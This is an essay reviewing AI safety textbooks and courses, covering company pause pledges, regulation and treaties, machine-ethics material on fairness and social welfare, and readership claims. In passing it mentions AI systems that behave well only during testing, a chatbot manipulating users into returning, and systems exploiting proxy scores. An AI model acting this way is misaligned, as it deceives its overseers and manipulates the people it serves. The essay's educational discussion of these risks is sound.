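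According to Martinet and colleagues, most frameworks commit the company to pausing development or release if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic has since weakened its commitment with version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026), the company's own page, describes a policy rebuilt around "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" and "Risk Reports".

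One argument for the new condition is that if only the careful companies stop, the careless ones will take the lead. But it also means the pledge lapses in a close race, when a company is most tempted to take risks. A student who relied on the Atlas would get Anthropic's current policy wrong. The same chapter's warning that internal policies "remain subject to companies' strategic interests" is now more useful than the example.

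Companies can also pause without having pledged to. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The pause was a real sacrifice, but the company chose when to start and end it.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Analysing it would be a good test of what students have learned from Hendrycks's chapter. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), and Hendrycks discusses versions of all three. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*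 (September 2026).

In Hendrycks's terms, the accord is closer to a standard than a regulation. He explains that governments can put force behind a voluntary standard by writing it into law or by giving contracts only to companies that meet it. Without a step like this, the accord depends on goodwill, as Anthropic's old pledge did.

### What states can enforce

Hendrycks describes the instruments available to states and the weaknesses of each. Industry experts who help write safety standards may favour their employers. Regulatory agencies may be short of staff, or their officials may hope to work for the companies they regulate. Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, but only up to what they own. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic that killed 1 per cent of the world's population, about 80 million people, damages of $1 million per death would come to $80 trillion.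 A company worth $1 trillion could pay little more than 1 per cent of that. Liability also does little to deter developers who believe their systems are safe. These points are still mostly current because they do not depend on any particular law.

CeSIA's *National Governance*, from the Atlas's first version, relies much more on current law. It says governments need safety standards, a way to see what developers are doing, and a way to make them comply. It explains the need for standards well by quoting the AI Act, which requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most powerful models. A company cannot tell from this phrase how much protection is adequate or what evidence would prove it, so somebody has to write a more detailed standard.

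The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. CeSIA correctly gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €900 million for a company with a turnover of €30 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. This power comes closer to an enforceable pause than any company's promise, although it does not stop the developer from training the model or selling it elsewhere.

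Students could easily miss two complications. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU also postponed part of the Act in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*), but that delay was for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment.

CeSIA's account of American law is out of date. It describes President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as measures that "will shape the future of AI development in the United States", but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Martinet mentions the revocation in a list of errors in the chapter's AI-generated audio, but Martinet and colleagues still write in the revised draft that the order requires companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is still worth learning because California used it in SB 53, a law of September 2025 that requires the largest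 developers to publish their safety frameworks.

Some smaller details also need correcting:

| Statement | Correction |
|---|---|
| CAIS textbook: OpenAI is a limited partnership owned by a non-profit | OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, as Martinet and colleagues note |
| CAIS textbook: Google acquired DeepMind in 2016 | It did so in 2014 |
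| Atlas: the AI Act automatically classes models above 10²⁵ operations as systemic risks | The Act presumes this, and a developer can contest it |
| Atlas: the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is still in development | The Commission published it in July 2025 |
| Atlas: Britain and the United States have AI Safety Institutes | In 2025 they became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
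| Atlas: Anthropic's 2023 policy influenced the compute thresholds in Biden's order | The paper cited for this first appeared in 2022, before the policy existed |

### What treaties could add

Martinet and colleagues argue that countries cannot manage AI alone. No country controls all AI development, the harm can cross borders, and each government fears that strict rules will drive business to laxer countries. They suggest, among other measures, that states publish limits that take effect only when others adopt matching ones, so that no state has to go first. They also suggest a United Nations body that could order an emergency pause and enforce it by restricting chips and cloud services.

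For civilian AI, Hendrycks considers international standards and certification. He recommends a paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, who propose that an international body certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries could then refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified ones, which would give countries that want to trade a reason to regulate. For military AI, Hendrycks considers agreements to stop the technology spreading, ways to verify compliance, and even a monopoly. The Atlas has no equivalent, so Hendrycks is the better starting point for students interested in arms control.

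Any treaty that limits AI would need a way to detect violations. Inspectors can look for nuclear activity with satellites and radiation detectors, but checking an AI developer could mean reading its code, which few companies would allow. Chips that record how they are used might give inspectors enough information without exposing trade secrets, but BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* points out that all parties, such as the United States and China, would have to agree to use them.

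The United States and China have only begun to talk. In September 2026 the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's computers and officials had days to explain. It would help much less in Hendrycks's story of automated war, in which the systems strike back before anyone could make a call.

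## Ethics: what AI should be made to value

Hendrycks devotes a 79-page chapter to machine ethics, the study of which values an AI system should act on and how to build them in. The chapter is about which goal to give a system, a question not settled by laws and treaties that limit what people may do with AI. Other chapters deal with the technical problem of getting a system to pursue a given goal.

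He considers law, fairness, economic growth, people's preferences, happiness and the welfare of society as a whole, and finds a serious fault in each. He ends with ways to act when nobody knows which moral theory is right. The order suits newcomers because he begins with standards that already govern their lives and turns to philosophy where those standards are inadequate.

### Law and the market

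The case for law is that citizens of a democracy have a say in it, whereas they can't settle by vote which ethical theory is correct. Generations of lawyers have also tested the law on real disputes. Hendrycks particularly likes its mixture of rules and standards. A $200 fine for driving above 70 mph is a rule. It is predictable, but it punishes someone who speeds up briefly to avoid a pedestrian and spares someone who takes a blind bend at exactly 70. A ban on unreasonable driving is a standard, which handles both cases but leaves more to the judge's discretion. An AI system is less likely to misread a specific rule, while a good standard is harder for it to get around.

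The main problem with relying on the law to guide AI is that much harmful or callous behaviour is legal. In the United States, people generally have no duty to rescue a stranger, even when it would be easy and safe. Most would help anyway because they have a conscience, but an AI system that only obeyed the law would not. Democracies have also passed laws that their citizens later found appalling, such as those that permitted slavery. And many crimes depend on what the offender knew or intended, which may not make sense for a machine. Hendrycks therefore treats the law as a minimum.

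Hendrycks gives the economy 15 pages, more than any other standard. Economic growth has accompanied enormous improvements in health and education, and under strict conditions a free market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off, but those conditions rarely hold. He imagines a company whose invention would make every employee a thousand times richer but has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The company might take the risk, since the worst it could suffer is bankruptcy.

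Economic value also doesn't depend on who receives it. Suppose a reader would pay up to $20 for a book and the seller would accept $10. At a price of $15, each gains $5. An AI system with exact data on what each customer would pay could charge $20, so that the seller gained $10 and the reader nothing. The total gain is $10 either way, so a system told to maximise it would rank the two prices equally.

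### Three kinds of fairness

Hendrycks covers three statistical definitions of fairness. Statistical parity requires a system to give favourable decisions to different groups at the same rate. Equalised odds requires the groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Calibration requires predicted probabilities to match actual rates, so that about 20 per cent of people with a predicted 20 per cent risk of defaulting on a loan do default.

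He explains that these definitions conflict, but gives no numbers to show how. In this invented example, a court uses software to predict which defendants will reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50, of whom 30 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Labelled low risk | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| False positives among those who do not reoffend | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
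| False negatives among those who reoffend | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The software is calibrated, because a high-risk label means a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in both groups and a low-risk label means a 20 per cent chance. But it fails equalised odds, because people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labelled high risk if they are in group A. It also fails statistical parity, because it labels half of group A high risk and only a quarter of group B.

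Hendrycks's real-world example is COMPAS, software that more than 100 American jurisdictions have used for such predictions. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS produced more false positives for African-American defendants and more false negatives for white ones. The software's creators replied that it was calibrated, and the table shows that both claims can be true.

According to Hendrycks, no system can satisfy all three definitions unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. However, perfect predictions would satisfy only calibration and equalised odds. They would fail statistical parity because they would label 40 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B high risk.

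Making AI fair therefore requires somebody to choose a definition of fairness, and some people will consider the result unfair. Deleting sensitive information does not avoid the choice. Amazon's tool for screening job applications marked down graduates of women's colleges because it had learned from past hiring in an industry dominated by men. Hendrycks recommends independent audits and involving the people affected in the design. He also notes that people are biased, and that a well-supervised system may do better.

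### Preferences and happiness

Another option is for AI to give people what they want. Hendrycks separates three meanings of this and connects two of them to methods for training AI.

Revealed preferences are the preferences people show through their choices. Inverse reinforcement learning relies on them because it infers goals from behaviour. Relying on them respects people's autonomy, but behaviour doesn't always show what people want. A smoker who lights a cigarette may want to quit, and someone who loses at chess did not want to lose. A system can also create the preferences it satisfies. For example, a chatbot might be friendly and then distant so that its user keeps coming back for more friendliness.

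Stated preferences are what people say they want, and developers use them when they train a model on human feedback. People are less likely to give in to temptation when they answer a question than when, for example, a cigarette is in front of them. However, they may give the respectable answer instead of the true one, and they cannot judge work they do not understand. It is also unclear which preferences should count. If parents want their children's wishes to come true, counting the parents' preference gives extra weight to the wishes of children with loving families.

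Idealised preferences are what people would want if they were properly informed. They exclude preferences that come from mistakes or manipulation, but nobody knows how to work out what they are. They may also be unwelcome. Hendrycks imagines a country music fan whose idealised preference is for opera, even though listening to it always makes him miserable.

That suggests aiming for happiness directly. Researchers have trained a model to score written scenarios by how pleasant people would find them. In one test, a runaway train was heading for three people, and a lever could divert it towards one. The model scored pulling the lever at −4.6 and doing nothing lower, at −7.9. Such scores could have helped Amazon's Alexa avoid telling a ten-year-old girl to touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a plug.

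Hendrycks suggests using the scores as an "artificial conscience" for a system with some other goal. The conscience subtracts a penalty from the expected reward of any action whose predicted effect on wellbeing falls below a threshold. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 from a harmful action and 7 from a harmless one. A penalty of 5 reduces the harmful action's reward to 5, so the agent chooses the harmless one. But if the harmful action's reward were 20, the agent would still choose it. Hendrycks writes that the conscience would block immoral actions, which is true only if the penalty exceeds anything the agent could gain from them.

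The main objection to making happiness an AI system's goal is that a powerful system might produce it with drugs or brain stimulation, which most people would not want. Some philosophers conclude that friendship, knowledge and achievement are good in themselves, whether or not people enjoy them. Critics call this view elitist because an AI system built on it might push people towards a life they dislike. The model's scores are also only a proxy, which a capable system could exploit.

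### Adding up a society

Even if an AI system could measure a person's wellbeing perfectly, it would still need a way to decide what to do when people's interests conflict. A social welfare function combines everyone's wellbeing into a single number. Suppose a system advises a government on two policies that affect three people. The first gives two of them a wellbeing of 10 and the third a 1, while the second gives each of them 6.

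| Rule | (10, 10, 1) | (6, 6, 6) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 21 | 18 | First |
| Wellbeing of the worst-off person | 1 | 6 | Second |
| Sum of square roots | 7.32 | 7.35 | Second, narrowly |

Utilitarians use the sum. The worst-off rule, or maximin, comes from the philosopher John Rawls. Adding the square roots is a prioritarian compromise, in which a gain counts for more if it goes to someone who has less. Raising a person from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the total, while going from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16.

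Systems with the same facts and equally good predictions could recommend opposite policies if they were given different values, without any of them malfunctioning. More data would not settle the disagreement. A developer who tells a system to maximise total wellbeing has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the comfort of two people can outweigh the misery of a third.

Hendrycks fits such rules into one formula:

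*W* = (*w*₁^(1−γ) + *w*₂^(1−γ) + … + *w*ₙ^(1−γ)) / (1 − γ)

Here *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the individual levels of wellbeing, and γ is the priority given to people who are worse off. If γ is 0, the formula gives the sum. If γ is 0.5, it ranks policies the same way the square roots do, and as γ grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of the worst-off rule. In the example above, the better policy changes when γ is about 0.48. Hendrycks says researchers can estimate a typical person's γ from the choices people make. Developers would then know what people's attitudes are, but not whether a system ought to adopt them.

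The square-root result is also sensitive to small changes in the numbers. If the third person's wellbeing under the first policy is 1.05 instead of 1, the first policy ranks higher. Nobody can measure wellbeing that precisely, so a sensible system would treat the policies as tied and ask someone.

Hendrycks's own example is a city that can afford one of three projects:

| | Health clinic | Education programme | Green park |
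|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Ben | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Cara | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Sum | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Worst-off person | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The park ranks first by sum, and the education programme by the worst-off rule. Six pages later, Hendrycks applies the worst-off rule again with different figures and chooses the clinic, which contradicts his table. Students who check the arithmetic will see the mistake, but those who skim may think they have misunderstood the rule.

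The city could hold a vote instead. Each project is one person's first choice, so the vote is a tie. Hendrycks uses this to introduce Arrow's impossibility theorem, under which no voting system based only on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. His table contains a better illustration than the tie. Two of the three people prefer the education programme to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to the park, and two prefer the park to the education programme, so every project loses to another by majority vote. Information about how strongly people feel can settle the choice. Developers who train a model on comparisons have a similar problem, since a comparison records which answer somebody preferred but not by how much.

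Hendrycks also supports the sum with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. As he summarises it, the sum is the only rule that ranks two options equally whenever everyone is indifferent between them, and that favours any change that helps somebody and harms nobody. But the square-root rule also meets both conditions unless there is risk. Suppose someone prefers a coin toss between a wellbeing of 16 and 0, which averages 8, to a certain 7. The square-root rule scores the coin toss at 2 and the certain outcome at 2.65, so it favours the certain outcome against the preference of the only person affected. Harsanyi's theorem is a good reason to use the sum for anyone who finds that unacceptable, but a prioritarian may think that protecting people from a wellbeing of 0 justifies going against their preference.

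Hendrycks, who spends two pages on digital minds, thinks AI systems might one day have feelings, and that some might get far more wellbeing than people do from the same resources. A system that maximised total wellbeing could then give nearly everything to those AI systems.

Governments mostly use cost-benefit analysis, which adds up money instead of wellbeing. In Hendrycks's example, a clinic costs $22.5 million over ten years and brings $40 million in benefits, including $5 million in pay for five doctors and $5 million for 20 support staff. He notes that the analysis counts these two sums equally, though the support staff probably need the money more. The website page *Social Welfare Functions* has a review question on the limits of this method, but none that asks students to calculate anything. It should have one, because working through an example is the quickest way to see how much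 the result depends on the rule.

### Acting under moral uncertainty

Hendrycks does not claim to know which moral theory is right, and thinks AI systems should not be certain either. In his example, a murderer asks Alex where Alex's friend Jordan is hiding. Alex is 60 per cent confident in utilitarianism, which strongly favours lying. He is 30 per cent confident in deontology, which judges actions by rules and here forbids lying, and 10 per cent confident in social contract theory, which mildly favours lying.

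The simplest method is to follow the theory Alex thinks is most likely, so he lies. This method ignores how much is at stake under the other theories. Alex would go ahead with an action even if he were 51 per cent confident in a theory under which it was mildly good and 49 per cent confident in one under which it was monstrous.

Alex could instead give each theory's verdict a number and weight it by his confidence:

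0.6 × 500 + 0.3 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × 100 = 10

The result is positive, so he lies. (The book prints the last verdict as 10 in the equation, though its table correctly has 100.) Hendrycks warns against trusting such a small margin. If Alex moved one percentage point of confidence from utilitarianism to deontology, the result would be −5 and he would tell the truth. Some theories also don't fit the method. If a theory holds that lying is infinitely wrong, it outweighs every other theory, however unlikely Alex thinks it is.

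The third method is a moral parliament, in which each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to Alex's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. If nobody changed their mind, there would be a 70 per cent chance that Alex would lie. Because the minority has some chance of winning, the majority has a reason to compromise. For example, the delegates might agree that Alex should withhold the truth without lying.

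Nobody knows what the delegates would agree to, so Alex can imagine whatever debate suits him. Hendrycks suggests that several AI systems could play the delegates. The website's *Moral Uncertainty* page lists transparency as one advantage of a parliament over values fixed in advance. People could read a record of the debate, but they would still have to trust that each system had represented its theory fairly.

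### What the safety books cover of present harms

Bias is not among the present harms that Hendrycks leaves to other authors, and it gets far more space than any other:

| Present harm | Where Hendrycks mainly discusses it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Section on fairness | About 11 pages |
| Privacy | Examples about location data and profiles of consumers | A few paragraphs |
| Surveillance | Section on the concentration of power, as a tool for permanent rule | Part of three pages |
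| Labour | Sections on inequality and on economic policy | Scattered passages, mostly about future automation |
| Environment | Emissions from training, as a cost that companies impose on others | One paragraph |

The fairness section is a respectable introduction, with cases from housing advertisements, medicine and content moderation. Readers will learn much less about the other harms. For instance, they will learn how surveillance might entrench a dictator, but little about what an employer may record today.

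The Atlas has no ethics chapter, and Grey and colleagues do not mention bias, privacy or jobs in their summaries of its nine chapters. The chapter closest to machine ethics is "Specification", which covers human feedback and Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles. Both methods convey values to a system but leave open whose values those should be. That question hardly matters in the chapter's backflip example, because people agree on what a backflip looks like, but it matters a great deal when the people who rate a chatbot's answers disagree about abortion. Elsewhere, the Atlas treats values mainly as something that could go wrong on a large scale, such as when a society permanently locks in its current ones.

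### Two free resources on AI ethics

In *Beneficial AI*, the chapter's summary on the book's website, Hendrycks (2024) recommends *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a free online textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. It covers essentially the same three definitions of fairness, under the names independence, separation and sufficiency, and proves when they conflict. It also explains that statistics alone cannot settle whether a decision is fair, because the same figures can have different causes. Other chapters cover American discrimination law, datasets and how to test real systems for discrimination.

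Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also ask when it is legitimate to automate a decision at all. They would encourage a student to ask first whether a court should treat people according to what similar people have done. Someone who has read only Hendrycks might go straight to choosing the best definition of fairness for the defendants in the table above.

UNESCO's *Global MOOC on the Ethics of AI* (massive open online course) is much broader and shorter, taking about ten hours. UNESCO built it with LG AI Research. Coursera hosts the course and describes it as a way to put into practice UNESCO's ethical framework, which 193 countries have endorsed. By August 2026, 7,999 people had enrolled, according to UNESCO's course page.

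The course's ten modules cover subjects including privacy and data governance, accountability, environmental sustainability, and safety and security, according to The Embassy of Good Science's wiki entry, *Global MOOC on the Ethics of AI*. The main syllabus therefore includes privacy and the environment, which Hendrycks mostly leaves to others. UNESCO also teaches students to apply human rights to AI, whereas Hendrycks mostly weighs up theories of wellbeing. In the example with three people, someone who thinks in terms of rights would ask why the third person has a wellbeing of only 1, and whether the first policy violates a right, before adding anything up.

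Students of these two resources would miss most of what the safety books are meant to teach. *Fairness and Machine Learning* is about discrimination, so it does not prepare readers for a system that behaves well only while being tested, or for a race between developers. The UNESCO course includes safety, but it covers ten modules in about ten hours, which leaves little time for the subject.

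## Courses, readers and evidence of learning

Hundreds of people a year read these textbooks for a course. The Center for AI Safety runs its own course on Hendrycks's book, while the Atlas team mostly gives its text and discussion guides to universities, bootcamps and local groups that do the teaching.

### The CAIS course

*AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the July to October 2024 run, describes a free, 13-week online course. For the first nine weeks, participants spend two to three hours a week on the readings and two hours in a video call with a small group and a facilitator. The first call is for introductions, and the other eight cover the curriculum. For the last four weeks, participants work on their own projects and meet weekly for feedback. The organisers expect the course to take about five hours a week, so that people can fit it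 around a full-time job.

Eight weeks of reading at two to three hours a week gives 16 to 24 hours, which should be enough for the whole book. Its eight chapters have 488 pages. At 450 words a page, they take about 15 hours to read at 240 words a minute, which is brisk for unfamiliar ideas, and 23 hours at 160. At the slower pace, the chapter on complex systems would take just under two hours and the one on collective action problems nearly four, so a group that read one chapter a week would sometimes run over. Grey's fellow students in the AISF groups complained about readings running over more than anything else.

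The course teaches the book's first two chapters in reverse order, so participants learn how AI works before they study catastrophic risks. That order suits beginners because Hendrycks's story of the system that behaves well only during testing is easier to follow for someone who knows how developers train a model.

Participants earn a certificate by attending the first nine weeks and submitting a project, so the certificate doesn't show how much they understood.

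The projects are better evidence of understanding. The Center for AI Safety's *Featured Projects* lists the best from two 2025 cohorts. In the spring, Alexander Golubski wrote about China's prospects for centralising its computing power by 2030, Joseph Chiarenzelli about empowering insiders to keep AI safe, and Devina Jain about how far to trust benchmark scores. In the summer, Sachit Malik worked on detecting attacks that hijack a system of several AI agents, and Marshall Jiang studied adversarial attacks and Gauss-Newton, a method for fitting models to data.

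Several of these subjects come directly from the book. Chiarenzelli's insiders, for instance, are in the same position as the chief risk officer who resigned in Hendrycks's story. But these projects are the best ones rather than typical ones, and Jiang is unlikely to have learned the Gauss-Newton method from a course for people without a technical background. To find out how much the course added, the organisers could ask participants to sketch a project in the first week and compare that sketch with the project they submit.

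### Which beginners can follow the book

The Center for AI Safety says its course assumes no technical knowledge of AI, while the publisher recommends the book to upper-level undergraduates and postgraduates. A political scientist could fit both descriptions. Someone who has not studied anything since school would struggle with parts of the book, including two of its formulas.

The formula for nines of reliability uses a logarithm. A reader who has forgotten logarithms can count the nines in 99.9 per cent and get three. The formula is necessary only for values that fall between whole numbers of nines, such as 99.5 per cent, which is 2.3 nines. Knowing that this is between two and three is enough to follow Hendrycks's argument, so the reader can skip the formula, as he promises.

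The formula for social welfare, which includes γ, the priority given to people who are worse off, is harder to skip. A reader who ignores the algebra can still learn that there are compromises between the sum and the worst-off rule, but cannot work out which policy a given γ favours. When γ is 1, the formula divides by zero, which can baffle readers who don't know that economists use logarithms instead. This amounts to multiplying the levels of wellbeing together. The product is 100 for the policy with wellbeing of (10, 10, 1) and 216 for the one with (6, 6, 6), so the second policy is better.

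A facilitator can get a group past a difficulty like this in a few minutes, so the Center's description seems fair for the course. The publisher's description is a better guide for anyone reading the book alone.

### A shorter course on Coursera

The Center for AI Safety announced a free Coursera course in October 2026, in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Hendrycks calls it an abridged and updated version of the textbook. It has three modules: what AI can do today and what drives its progress, the major risks, and governance. The organisation's home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, lists malicious use, competitive pressures and loss of control as examples of risks.

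These descriptions do not mention safety engineering, complex systems or machine ethics, which fill 182 pages of the textbook. The modules may include parts of them, but a course this short can't cover them in much depth. That is a loss, because those chapters contain most of what would be new to students of the Atlas.

The update is most valuable for the first and third modules, because AI capabilities change every few months and laws and company policies change nearly as often, whereas the Swiss cheese model will be the same in ten years. A shorter course also suits people who cannot spare 65 hours over 13 weeks.

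Enrolment will be a poor measure of the course's success because joining an open online course usually takes a few clicks, while the cohort course requires an application and a weekly meeting. UNESCO's enrolment figure for its Coursera course, for example, does not measure how many people reached the tenth module.

### Teaching with the Atlas

Teachers have used the Atlas in several kinds of course. The formats in this table come from the AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses*, and the student numbers come from the team's 2025 Manifund application.

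| Course | Format | Students |
|---|---|---|
| ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay | Seven two-hour sessions and a project, within a master's programme | About 100 a year |
| University of British Columbia (UBC), Vancouver | Seven-week reading group | 30 to 50 |
| ML4Good | Ten-day bootcamps | 250 a year |
| AI Safety Collab | Eight weeks, with an optional four-week project | About 80 |

The European Network for AI Safety runs AI Safety Collab. Participating local groups have included those in Hungary, London and Norway, and one for Russian speakers.

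Each organiser sets the conditions for a certificate, but students typically have to attend at least 80 per cent of the sessions (seven in an eight-session course), read the textbook, join the discussions and submit a project or equivalent. If half the students stopped coming by the fourth week, as Grey recalled from his AISF groups, at most half could earn the certificate.

The discussion guides seem to matter a good deal. Camille Berger, who co-led the Turing Seminar in Paris while the Atlas was still in development, wrote on Manifund that the guide "did most of the heavy-lifting" by providing intriguing and entertaining questions for the class. This makes the book itself harder to judge, because if a class learned a lot, some of the credit belongs to the questions and to Berger.

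The Atlas team cited a 2024 retrospective in which facilitators from 13 university groups asked for discussion guides, PDFs and printed copies. Students wanted more diagrams, broader coverage and, above all, more explanation of how the concepts connect. A list of links also lacks this explanation, so the team had reason to take that request seriously.

### Who the students are

The Center for AI Safety recruits experts from outside computer science. Edson (2025), in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, invited political scientists to join the cohort that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. He argued that AI could disrupt the balance of power between countries and that political scientists could help prevent conflict with their expertise. Many already know the Prisoner's Dilemma and theories of bargaining, so they should find parts of the book easy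 and would probably get more from the chapters on machine learning and single-agent safety.

In *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, Smith (2025) approached a different group, researchers who apply social choice theory to AI. Hendrycks's chapter on ethics covers this theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Smith, a programme manager at the Center for AI Safety, also offered lecture slides to anyone who wanted to teach from the book.

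The Atlas has a more technical readership. The ENS students are taking a master's degree in mathematics and machine learning, and ML4Good trains people for technical work on AI safety, though one of its bootcamps focused on governance. Members of local AI safety groups already think the subject is worth several hours a week. Their opinions are a good guide to how the book would suit similar people, but not to what a sceptical engineer or a civil servant would think of it.

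The Atlas team describes its growth as "organic" and says that course organisers choose the book on merit. This is convincing for UBC and AI Safety Collab, which both decided to use it again. But Segerie founded ML4Good and teaches the seminar at ENS, so it is unsurprising that both use his book. By the team's figures, these two account for about 350 students a year, roughly three-quarters of those in the table.

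### Totals, yearly figures and projections

Both publishers report impressive readership numbers, but the numbers measure different things. Most of the AI Safety Atlas's numbers come from its own publication, *Impact*.

| Figure | Whom it covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 | Students of the CAIS course by June 2025 | Running total |
| 1000+ | Students of the CAIS course by late 2026 | Running total |
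| About 150 | University students who use the Atlas | Yearly |
| 550+ | People in training programmes that use the Atlas | Presented as yearly |
| 1000+ | Students the Atlas has "directly reached" | Apparently a running total, without dates |
| 7,300 | Independent readers of the Atlas | Yearly projection |

Smith gave the first CAIS figure, and the Center for AI Safety later advertised the course as "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders". That number of students is plausible after several more cohorts, though "leaders" expresses a hope about what they will do next.

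The Atlas's figure of 550+ for training programmes may be too high. It adds ML4Good's 250 students a year to the more than 300 people who took part in AI Safety Collab in the second quarter of 2025. However, the team's list of courses gives 236 participants for a "record-breaking" round of AI Safety Collab. The list has only two other completed rounds of the main programme, a pilot and one in summer 2024, so the 236 and the 300+ probably describe the same round. One figure may count the people whom the organisers accepted and the other those who turned up. Using 236 lowers the total to about 490.

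Several local groups have their own entries on the list of courses "using Atlas materials" although they took part in AI Safety Collab, so adding up the entries may count the same students twice. The list also goes back to the first ML4Good bootcamp, which took place before the Atlas came out, so those students can at most have used early drafts.

The team's earlier claim to donors that it had reached over 400 students within six months has a similar problem. The total is only that high if it includes a full year of ML4Good and ENS students. Half a year of those students would be about 175 people, and adding AI Safety Collab and UBC brings the total to roughly 300.

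The team forecast 7,300 independent readers from its website statistics. The number is exactly 20 a day for 365 days, which may be how the team arrived at it. The team says it includes students, so it overlaps with the other figures. Website statistics are also a crude way to count readers. They can count somebody who uses a phone and a laptop as two people, and they may not distinguish a visitor who leaves after a minute from one who finishes all nine chapters.

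The publishers produced all of these figures themselves. They have the best records, but they also want to attract students and donors. More importantly, none of the figures measures how many people finished a course. If completion rates matched those in Grey's AISF groups, about 170 to 300 of every 1,000 people who started would finish. The real number could be much higher, and the organisers could easily publish it, because they know how many people they accepted and how many earned certificates.

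### Ratings and reviews

Readers of the Atlas gave its newer chapters an average of 4.2 out of 5 and its older ones 3.7, according to the team's application on Manifund. The team is aiming for 4.5 in readers' ratings of how well they understood a chapter and how likely they are to recommend it. It attributes the improvement to experience and to its new writing process, which uses AI tools to search the literature.

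That may be right, but the ratings could rise without any improvement. Suppose ten students rate an early chapter, five giving it a 4 and five a 3, for an average of 3.5. If the five who gave it a 3 then leave the course, a later chapter of the same quality will average 4, an increase as large as the one the team reported. Dropout can't explain everything, because the new method also went into parts of "Risks", the second chapter, but the team could check by comparing only the ratings of students who had read both chapters.

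An average rating is also hard to interpret without knowing how many ratings it is based on. If ten people rate a chapter, one reader who changes a 5 to a 1 lowers the average by 0.4. With 200 people, the same change lowers it by 0.02.

High satisfaction is also common in courses of this kind. The organisers of the *Better Futures Fellowship*, a course on how to improve the long-term future, report an average recommendation score of 8.97 out of 10 across 11 runs of various AI safety courses. People who choose to spend their evenings discussing a subject they care about with a friendly group will often enjoy it, so their scores are weak evidence of which textbook explains things best.

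Nearly all the comments on the Manifund funding application are enthusiastic, as one would expect, but some are from people who had read little of the book. Maxime Riche, a safety research engineer, praised the chapter on evaluations as a clear and fairly deep introduction, but said he had read only part of the Atlas. The team quotes his praise on its website without that qualification. Gustavo Lacerda said he had not spent much time reading the Atlas and was mainly recommending Grey as a teacher.

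Alejandro Acelas left the most useful comment. He had not read the whole textbook either, but he had watched a talk based on its chapter on risks and checked two of the talk's claims about biology. According to the talk, language models had instructed students on every step of ordering a deadly pathogen. Acelas pointed out that the models' plans contained many critical failures and would not have worked. According to the talk, 36 teams of students had also managed to order the Spanish flu virus. Acelas replied that a world-renowned expert had helped them get past the suppliers' safety checks, and that they would still have had to assemble the virus from fragments in a laboratory. The number also seems wrong. It probably comes from a test in which one group of researchers placed orders with 38 suppliers, 36 of which delivered.

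Both omissions made AI or biotechnology look more dangerous than the research had shown. Acelas still thought the talk was good, and said he would rather have it at an ML4Good bootcamp than not, provided that participants also heard other perspectives. A lecturer could include his corrections in about a minute. Without them, students might repeat the claims to someone who knows the research and lose credibility.

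A full independent review would apply this kind of checking to a whole book. In *Make America AI Ready*, Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) reviewed a much smaller course, a free one from the US Department of Labor that teaches people about AI by text message for ten minutes a day over a week. The reviewers, who included *Fairness and Machine Learning* co-author Arvind Narayanan, judged it on technical accuracy, framing and ideology, scope, commercial entanglements, agency and pedagogical quality.

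Castleman and colleagues liked the course's repeated advice to check what AI produces, but found that it contradicted itself on privacy. On the last day, it warned people never to share medical records or income data with AI tools, but earlier in the week it had told them to paste in their CV, share their monthly expenses and enter medical symptoms. A reviewer has to read the whole course to find a contradiction like this.

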